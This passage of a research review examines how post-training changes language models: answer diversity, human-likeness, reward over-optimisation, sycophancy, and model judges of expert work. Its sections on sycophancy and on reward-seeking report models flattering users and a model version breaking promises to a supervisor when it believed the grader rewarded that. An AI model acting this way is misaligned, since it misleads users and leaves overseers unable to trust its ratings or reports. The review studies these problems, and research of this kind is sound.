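Across all the questions, tuning helped large models and hurt several small ones. It raised the score of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 13.3 to 27.6 and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 1.2 to 16.6, but it lowered the score of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 8.8 to −12.0.

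Hu and colleagues used regressions to separate the harm done by lost entropy from the other effects of tuning. Tuning lowered the normalised entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11 on average. A full unit of entropy corresponded to 15.6 points, so the drop accounted for a loss of about 1.7 points. The other effects of tuning added 6.5 points, for a net gain of 4.7. They suggest that the 6.5 points come largely from following instructions better.

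The difference between base and tuned models could also come from how SimBench obtains their answers. It uses token probabilities for base models and written percentages for tuned ones, so its regressions cannot separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the method. When SimBench read tuned models by token probabilities too, scores fell sharply for every model tested this way, in many cases to far below zero. Using written percentages therefore favours the tuned models.

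The OLMo-2 models, predecessors of Olmo 3, allow a fairer comparison between the later stages, because Hu and colleagues asked for written percentages at every stage after the base model:

| SimBench score | Base | Instruction tuning | + DPO | + Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

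DPO improved the two larger models' estimates of disagreement, in one case by 30 points, but worsened the smallest model's. Reasoning training changed each score by less than two points. Feedback training can evidently make a model better at estimating disagreement, although the formula above suggests it makes the model's own answers more uniform.

### The same measure before and after tuning

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30% probability. It answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly wrote 70% and 30%. Over five such tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 when the model drew answers one at a time and 0.03 when it described the distribution.

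Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, would not solve this. On some tasks GPT-4o favoured its top answer so strongly that recovering a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the maximum is 2.

Jang and colleagues then drew answers in the same way from base models and their tuned versions. With tuning, the average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The distance fell in some cases, such as a 70/30 target where Llama went from 0.15 to 0.02. Rewards are not the only cause of the overall increase, because Mistral's developers describe its tuning as imitation of example responses without reinforcement learning.

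An OLMo-2 model got worse at every stage, from 0.24 as a base model to 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reasoning training. More training does not by itself have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 that its developers trained further on trillions of tokens, mostly computer code, scored 0.17, slightly better than the base model. Jang and colleagues also added different fractions of the change that tuning makes to a model's parameters. The larger the fraction, the further the answers moved from the target.

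The same pattern appears in free choices, which are a less artificial task than random draws. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) computed the exact probabilities that 15 pairs of base and tuned models gave to each number when choosing one out of 30. Several base models chose almost uniformly, and tuning concentrated the choices. The favourite number varied between models, and the base model's preferences did not predict it, so tuning does more than exaggerate existing preferences. Gemma 3 4B, for example, favoured 17 only after tuning.

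*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test on real behaviour. The researchers collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people press a key to show whether a word such as "seaplane" exists. The researchers gave each model the transcript up to a response and recorded the probability it assigned to the key the participant pressed. They used this measure for both base and tuned models, which avoids the problem with SimBench.

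Tuned models predicted people less well than their base versions in almost every comparison. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations (Cohen's d) for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, so these drops are very small. But for instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

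This measure penalises narrow distributions heavily and is essentially the loss that base models learn to minimise, so a worse score after tuning could reflect lost variety alone. But Binz and colleagues also found that the tuned models' top answer was right less often. That would not happen if tuning only concentrated probability on the answer that was already most likely, so tuning also changed which answer was most likely. Binz and colleagues suggest that reasoning training replaces people's rules of thumb with the correct method.

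Results on survey-like data agree. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) covers seven datasets, most of them of human answers. On every task, instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama were further from the target distributions than their base models were. The main counterexample is *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), in which tuned models equalled or beat their base models in every family, though all the models did poorly. That benchmark tests what models know about distributions in real populations, so the result fits the finding that tuning can improve a model's knowledge of a distribution while making its own answers less varied.

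### Training on people's choices

Tuning can also bring a model closer to people, depending on what the model learns from. Centaur is a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained on the choices participants made in psychology experiments. On SimBench, Centaur scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

The instruction-tuned model did best where people agreed, and its advantage faded as disagreement grew. Centaur, like a base model, was weaker where people agreed and improved as disagreement grew. The mechanism predicts this, because a model that learns to predict many people's actual choices is still penalized for ignoring the less popular ones.

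The 8-billion-parameter versions rank differently. Minitaur, the small version of Centaur, scored 14.5, while the base model scored 4.1 and the instruction-tuned model −0.2. Minitaur also scored higher than Centaur, which is almost nine times larger. The ranking at 70 billion parameters may therefore depend heavily on how well the large instruction-tuned model writes percentages.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments it had not been trained on. It predicted people's responses better by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, about twice the size of the drop they found after reasoning training. Training a base model further therefore does not inevitably cause such a drop.

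### How much of the base model's variety is noise

A base model can give varied answers because it reflects many points of view or because it makes many different mistakes. Liu's comparison of the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B shows how hard it is to tell which. Liu asked each version 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and repeated each question ten times. The base model gave an average of 9.26 distinct answers out of ten and the tuned model 3.58. All ten of the tuned model's answers were alike on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

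Liu counted two answers as the same if at least 40% of the letter pairs found in either one appeared in both, so answers with the same meaning but different wording can count as distinct. When Liu instead grouped the tuned model's answers to all 790 questions by meaning, the share of questions with only one distinct answer rose from 40% to 79%. The base model's 9.26 answers probably include many rewordings too.

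The count also depends on the length of the answers, which Liu had cut off at 40 tokens. In a test with 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 increased the tuned model's count from 3.02 to 8.30, because longer texts have more room to differ in wording. This does not remove the gap entirely, since all ten of the tuned model's answers were still alike on 8% of the questions, which almost never happened with the base model.

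Liu reports that the base model's answers were meaningful rather than random text, but bases this on reading examples, not on counting errors. TruthfulQA consists of factual questions. If a model gives nine different answers to one of them, most are probably wrong or mean the same thing, and there is no human response distribution to compare them with. The fall from 9.26 to 3.58 is good evidence that tuning makes answers more alike, but weak evidence about whether it makes them less like people's.

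*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) helps to estimate how much of the variety comes from mistakes. It measures how far a model's responses to the same question lie from their average, using a network that converts text into points in space:

| Spread of responses | Base, all | Base, correct only | Tuned, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| OLMo | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Nemotron | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

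Excluding the base models' wrong answers removes roughly half of the difference in spread between base and tuned models, slightly less than half for Qwen and OLMo and more for Nemotron. The base models' correct answers alone are still more varied than all of the tuned models' answers, so mistakes don't fully explain the difference.

For some purposes, tuning increases useful variety. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted differences only among valid outputs, such as programs that work. Tuned models produced more duplicates among their good outputs than models without preference training, but they produced so many more good outputs that these were more varied overall. By contrast, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that base models wrote more varied replies to Reddit conversations than tuned models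 did. Variety is more clearly desirable there because people's replies vary, but gibberish would also raise the paper's diversity scores.

The effect also depends on the training recipe. In the Zephyr models, the number of distinct answers fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after instruction tuning and to 8.01 after DPO. The two stages reduced the count by almost the same amount, although Liu attributes the narrowing to DPO. In Tülu 3, the count fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after instruction tuning, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and reasoning training. Both recipes used β = 0.1, so β alone does not determine how much the range of answers narrows. The preference data and the amount of training also matter.

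### Reasoning training and disagreement between people

People who label text for researchers often disagree for good reasons, for example about whether a post is hateful. Models have long been poor at predicting this disagreement. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) found that instruction-tuned models matched people worst on the items people disagreed about most. A 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 did worse than RoBERTa, a 355-million-parameter model trained for the task.

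Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether reasoning helps models predict the spread of human labels. The labels covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion, and which of two chatbot responses is more helpful. They compared feedback-trained models that answered directly, the same models told to think step by step, and reasoning-trained models built on the same base models. They tested each at five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters, with and without worked examples, and had the models either write percentages or answer repeatedly, for a total of 60 setups.

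On the most divided items, where between a third and a half of the labellers disagreed with the majority, written percentages matched people's labels better than repeated answers did in 98% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues therefore used written percentages to compare the kinds of reasoning. On those items, reasoning-trained models beat their feedback-trained counterparts in only 18% of comparisons, but thinking step by step improved the feedback-trained models in 70%.

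Averaging their results over the five sets of labels shows how large the differences were:

| Average distance from people, most divided items | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback-trained, direct answer | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Feedback-trained, step by step | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Reasoning-trained | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Without examples, the reasoning-trained models did slightly better than feedback-trained models that answered directly, and clearly worse only than ones that thought step by step. None of the averages is good, because on items this divided, always predicting an even split would never be off by more than 0.17. The researchers did not tell the models that the items were chosen for being divided, but did instruct them to consider possible disagreement.

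On a random selection of items, where people mostly agreed, the reasoning-trained models were closer to people in 62% of comparisons. So the harm is concentrated on items where people disagree, as the harm from tuning was in SimBench. Ni and colleagues also made the reasoning-trained models reason for longer, by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with the word "Wait", and found no significant improvement on the divided items.

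The study provides limited evidence about reinforcement learning because only the largest reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, went through reasoning training itself. The four smaller ones learned by imitating R1's output, so their results show the effect of adopting R1's style of reasoning, which may differ from the effect of reinforcement learning.

That style may well be the problem. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which R1 and its feedback-trained counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's responses focused on the labelling guidelines, on the assumption that everyone would apply them in the same way, while V3's discussed how people from different backgrounds might react. The same approach can help find the majority answer. When the researchers asked for the most likely label ten times and used the most common reply, reasoning-trained models beat feedback-trained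 ones in 62.5% of comparisons.

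## Does more training on human feedback produce what people prefer?

Raters clearly prefer the responses of feedback-trained models to those of base models. But more feedback training helps only up to a point, because the model learns from a network's predictions of what raters will choose, and those predictions contain errors. If training goes on too long, the predicted score can keep rising while the responses get worse. People also sometimes approve of a response at first and regret it later.

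### A small tuned model against a large untuned one

The classic evidence comes from InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from versions of the base model GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example responses for instruction tuning and ranked responses for RLHF.

The contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. With both models at 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included examples of the kind of response wanted, the figure fell to 71%. Adding the examples closed about half the gap between the models, from 1.73 to 0.90 on the Bradley–Terry scale. This suggests that much of what tuning adds is an understanding of what the user is asking for.

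In this comparison, a hundredfold increase in size did less to satisfy raters than tuning did. Size may still matter once a model has been tuned, and the small model may have known less than the large one. The choice of tuning data mattered too. Ouyang and colleagues tuned the largest GPT-3 on two big collections of public language tasks, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time. Those collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically, while customers mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming.

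A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group. But both groups came from the same vendors, and because they had not written most of the prompts, they had to guess what the customers wanted.

### What a reward model learns

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single score. The loss is −ln p, as in next-token training, but p is the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's choice. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other, p is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, p is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

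The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose data they were trained on, and 70% of those made by other contractors. Even a perfect reward model would make many errors, because two contractors agreed only 73% of the time. If the contractors were unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the best possible accuracy would be 73%. If the level of disagreement were the same on every pair, it would be 84%.

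### Do larger reward models predict preferences better?

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In each pair, the answer with more net votes counted as the preferred one. The effect of scale depended on the type of test:

| Test | Effect of more training data |
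|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and well-written but irrelevant answers | Loss fell steadily at all three sizes |
| Telling correct answers from incorrect ones in mathematics, code and factual knowledge | The smallest model did not improve, the middle one improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the largest improved on all |
| Predicting subjective preferences | No size improved, and loss rose in some cases |

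The subjective tests used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers, along with ratings by trained annotators and by GPT-4. The 72-billion-parameter model did not do noticeably better on these tests than the 7-billion-parameter one.

Wang and colleagues trace part of this to style. Early in training, a reward model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when that answer was the longer of the two, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter. With more training, accuracy rose on pairs where the preferred answer was shorter and held steady on the rest. Larger models also relied less on length, which lowers their scores on tests whose raters like long answers. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model did beat the middle one on human-labelled tests, but more data still did not help.

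The trend may be missing partly because voters on Stack Exchange and visitors to Chatbot Arena may prefer different answers. Wang and colleagues also trained their models further on 800,000 pairs from other sources. The 72-billion-parameter version then predicted 68.9% of Chatbot Arena choices, about two points more than the 7-billion version's 66.8%. On a test of academic knowledge, the larger model scored 79.3%, nine points more than the smaller model's 70.3%.

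*Beyond Correctness* (2025) isolates taste by comparing pieces of writing of similar objective quality. Standard reward models chose the preferred piece 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and models with 27 billion parameters did worse than those with 7 billion. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing reached 81.8%. Taste is therefore more predictable than the standard models' scores indicate, and the type of reward model mattered more than its size.

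### Over-optimisation

Training against a reward model finds responses that score highly, including some that do so only because the reward model is wrong. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each of these smaller models. During training, the smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell.

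For reinforcement learning, the true reward R followed this formula:

R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, so it measures how far training has moved the model. The constant α describes the initial gain, and β how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. (This β is different from the penalty constant in the training objective.) With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula gives:

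| Distance d | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 5 | 7.4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward R | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 0 | −1.51 |

The peak is where the slope, α − β − β log d, equals zero, so d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 2.7. At d = 7.4 the model is no better than when training began, and beyond that it is worse. The formula was fitted to experiments, and Gao and colleagues note that it probably fails near d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

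Larger reward models gave better results. In reinforcement learning, α stayed almost the same as the reward models grew, so the improvement came from a smaller β. If β fell from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak would move from 2.7 to 4.5 and the highest true reward would rise from 1.36 to 1.79. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

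Making the language model itself larger had less effect. A 6-billion-parameter model started out better than a 1.2-billion one and gained less from the training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much like stopping the training earlier. The true reward at any given distance was no higher with the penalty than without it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

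DPO is also subject to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

### What newer work adds

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their model, the quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution, and the gain grows roughly as

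√(min{log M, K})

where K is the KL divergence that training may use. When K is the smaller term, the gain grows with the distance d, as it does at first in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. When log M is smaller, moving the model further adds nothing, and more data adds little. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%, and doubling it would take a trillion.

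The formula fitted well in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The labels again came from a large reward model, with 70 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a language model on the reward, so their formula still needs testing with people and with full training.

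In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models on creative writing. Their reward models were "judges", language models that pick the better of two stories. The reference was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. Increasing the size of a judge that only gave verdicts improved the stories, even when the judge was already larger than the model it was training. This agrees with Gao and colleagues.

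However, more accurate judges often trained worse models. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference more often than judges that answered directly. But the models trained by the direct judges reached higher peak performance in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate test of one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better model than a later version with 82.3%. A judge's accuracy on existing stories does not show how it will rate the unusual stories a model writes during training.

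Larger writers also appeared to exploit a reasoning judge sooner. An 8-billion-parameter model's quality peaked after about 130 training steps and a 4-billion-parameter model's after about 320, while two smaller models were still near their peaks when training ended at about 460. Gao and colleagues found no such difference, but they measured training by distance from the starting model rather than by steps, and a larger model may cover that distance in fewer steps. With direct judges, larger writers did better throughout.

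Raychev and colleagues do not show that people would prefer the stories from the direct judges. The reference judge was also a direct judge, so it may have favoured those stories, and a different large model chose them in only 42 of 80 comparisons. The winning method also made the stories less varied. In one setting, 94% of the stories at the peak had the same opening line.

### Immediate approval and considered judgement

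Even a reward model that predicted every rating perfectly would reproduce the raters' mistakes. Raters usually judge a response as soon as they read it, before anyone has acted on the advice. *RLHS* (2025) tested whether this timing matters. Participants consulted a model, decided whether to buy a product and rated the model. They then learned how the decision would have turned out and rated the model again. A model trained on immediate feedback lost much of its approval at the second rating. A model trained on feedback that took some of the consequences into account scored much higher at the second rating and only very slightly lower at the first.

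The experiment covers one 8-billion-parameter model and one kind of decision, where the outcome soon becomes clear. The second rating would be harder to collect for advice about a career or a marriage. Recommender systems had the same problem before chatbots did. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) notes that many people watch more television than they endorse in retrospect, and proposes asking users to review their past month instead of counting their clicks.

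### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. People may approve of a sycophantic answer at first but judge it less favourably on reflection. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that raters might reward it because agreement feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake.

A slight preference among raters can change a model's behaviour substantially. Suppose raters prefer the response that agrees with a mistaken user in 52.5% of comparisons, which gives a reward gap of 0.10. With a penalty constant of 0.1, perfect training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7. A model that agreed half the time before would then agree 73% of the time, while one that almost never agreed would still rarely do so.

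Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they compared the scores of 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On about 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Generating more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made a model more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the others. Feedback training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the mix of questions.

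This helps to explain a result that seems to clear feedback training of blame. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the families, their results are:

| Sycophancy score (%) | Base | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
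| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Flattering or indulgent advice | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Preference training (here, DPO or a similar method) raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. Instruction tuning had a much larger effect, raising two of the three scores and lowering the other. The largest increase late in training came from reasoning training, even though that stage uses no human raters. Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% after it.

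Sycophancy in these models therefore does not come mainly from preference training. Human approval may still be an indirect cause, because other language models wrote most of the instruction-tuning examples for at least one of the families, Tülu 3. If those models had learned to please raters, Tülu 3 could have learned the same habit from their examples. The models studied are also small, and a company that trains directly on its users' ratings could see a larger effect. Shapira and colleagues cite one such case, which OpenAI attributed to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals.

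Researchers still disagree about how sycophantic base models are. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which base models rarely gave up a correct answer when a user merely challenged it, but later versions did. Yang and colleagues found high sycophancy scores for base models, possibly because they used stronger objections, including some with justifications and citations.

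The effect of model size on sycophancy is also unclear. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models were more sycophantic. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) tested small models that score images of fantasy characters and found that the larger ones were much less sycophantic (a correlation of −0.96). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the trend depends on the setting and that differences in model family and preference data may partly explain it.

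### Siding with the grader

A model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever users want. As long as the grader rewards what users want, such a model behaves exactly like one that tries to help them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell the two apart by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. If both copies write code in the style the grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences rather than the users'.

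The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, applied this to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and the leadership, behaviour changed much less over the run. The increase therefore seems specific to the grader, although it was weak or uncertain on some tests.

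They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse:

| Promises broken | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
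| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other version when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, but far less honest when it had learned the opposite. A developer who tested it only under the first condition would conclude that training had made it more trustworthy.

The grader in these documents is an automatic program that scores code, so the experiment does not show that training on human ratings has the same effect. The experiment also used intermediate versions of o3 that had not been through safety training. But human raters are also graders, and a model that learned to seek their approval in this way would get high ratings as long as they could recognise a good response, so we could not tell from those ratings what it would do when they could not recognise one.

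## Do stronger models grade work as human experts do?

Stronger models do not reliably grade more like experts. Given detailed written criteria, even fairly small models can come close to human ratings. Leading models do little better than chance at predicting which research proposals experts prefer, but the experts themselves hardly agree with one another on that task.

### What to compare a judge with

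A language model acting as a judge writes a score for a piece of work or picks the better of two pieces, usually using a rubric (a list of criteria) that a person supplies. Unlike a standard reward model, it needs no training on human ratings.

The simplest measure of a judge, how often it agrees with a person, can be misleading. If a teacher passes 90 essays out of 100, a judge that passes every essay agrees with the teacher 90% of the time, even if it reads none of them. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). In this example, chance agreement is also 90%, so the judge's kappa is 0.

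How good a model's agreement with experts looks also depends on how often experts agree with each other. A model that agrees with an expert 70% of the time looks mediocre if two experts agree 95% of the time, and very good if they agree 70% of the time. But a model can exceed the human rate by siding with the majority. When people split 60 to 40, two people picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 60% of the time.

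In 2024, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues first posted JUDGE-BENCH, an early attempt to compare model judges with people on many tasks. It combined 20 datasets of human judgements. The 11 models they tested did well on some datasets and badly on others, depending on the quality being judged, the expertise of the human judges, and whether a person or a machine had written the text. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones are still uneven.

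### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Some developers hope to automate such research, and an automated researcher would have to decide which projects are worth doing.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was what research could help anticipate attacks that nobody had designed tests for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time researcher). Four of them scored each question's proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

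To check the scores, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair:

| Agreement with the other pair, by the researcher's confidence | Weak | Medium | Strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Discussion raised agreement only when a researcher was strongly confident, not overall, and the 68% comes from just 65 comparisons. The benchmark therefore uses only strongly confident judgements made after discussion. It also requires the researcher's scores for the two proposals to differ by at least two points, and limits each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, many of which combine proposals written for different questions.

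For most pairs of proposals from different questions, no researcher outside the labeller's discussion pair had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew each proposal's score at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. The result matched the label 77% of the time, excluding ties. This may understate human agreement, because one researcher's 3 can be another's 4. On the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. But these are the clear cases, and researchers would agree less often on proposals picked at random.

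The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. Kimi K3 scored 59% and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are far stronger at general tasks but scored only 51% and 48%.

With 92 pairs, the 95% interval around each score is about ten points either way. A judge guessing at random would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and Fable 5 is only at the edge of that range. The 19 scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is almost exactly what 19 judges guessing at random would produce. The best of those 19 would reach 60% about half the time. The ranking is therefore very little evidence of which model judges research best.

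The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is better supported, but its size is uncertain. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model that misjudges one of them can lose several points. On the 52 pairs without these proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a gap of 8 points instead of 17.

Newer models did not clearly do better. The six released before May 2026 averaged 50% and the 13 released from May to July averaged 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

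### Too little time and information

Both the researchers and the models may have judged the proposals with too little information or deliberation. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. In an analysis of the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about relevant earlier work. More time would presumably have prevented some of these disagreements. The models judged from the text in the prompt, often with only a few thousand tokens of reasoning.

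The models also had nobody to discuss the proposals with. The 77% comes from researchers who had discussed them, so it should not be read as the accuracy of a lone expert. Before discussion, strongly confident researchers whose scores differed by at least two points agreed with the other pair only 59% of the time on proposals from different questions and 46% on proposals from the same question. Neither figure is higher than Fable 5's 60%. The comparison is imperfect because the models had to match the revised labels, which a researcher working alone might also match more often.

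More reasoning helped Fable 5. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats, so more reasoning alone does not seem to be enough.

Models look much better when they and human experts are judged by experimental results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs machine-learning experiments for a fixed problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model uses the results to design the next ones. The benchmark compares each model with the best attempt by a human expert on each of eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computation to reach the same score. The size of the advantage is uncertain, but the whole interval favours the model.

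The model in this test can recover from a poor choice because it sees the result of each experiment. It also doesn't have to decide whether the problem is worth studying. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) evaluates study design and choice of question separately in political science. The newest models' study designs were better than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but their questions mostly were not. An earlier test, *TastyBench* (2025), found models poor at predicting how quickly papers would gain citations, but cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

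### Short answers and chatbot replies

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combines 890 results from studies in which models scored children's short answers to the same ten school questions, which come with a scoring guide. It measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa in which an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one.

Larger models agreed slightly more with human graders, but only when the analysis allowed for differences between studies and training methods. In the simplest analysis, they did slightly worse. Hardy warns that only the direction of the effects can be trusted, so we cannot use them to estimate how much larger a model would need to be to match a teacher.

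Models did worse on questions about reading than on questions about science, and GPT-style models did worse than encoders, an older kind of model that reads text in both directions at once. The best systems combined several models, each trained to grade a single question. The best results from prompting GPT-4 or GPT-4.1 without such training were far below those of systems from 2012. These models are now old, so their low scores are weak evidence about current models.

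Hardy also found no link between how well human graders agreed on a question and how well models scored it. Some of the questions that were easiest for people to grade were among the hardest for models. If this holds generally, a school can't assume that a model will grade a question well just because its teachers do. However, the estimate of 0.00 is based on only ten questions and is very imprecise, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.28. The study could easily have missed a moderate link in either direction.

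*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the instructions given to a model judge matter. Three people had rated each reply by a shopping chatbot from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Four open models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters then rated the same replies, using either a short rubric or the longer guidelines written for the human raters. The paper used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement.

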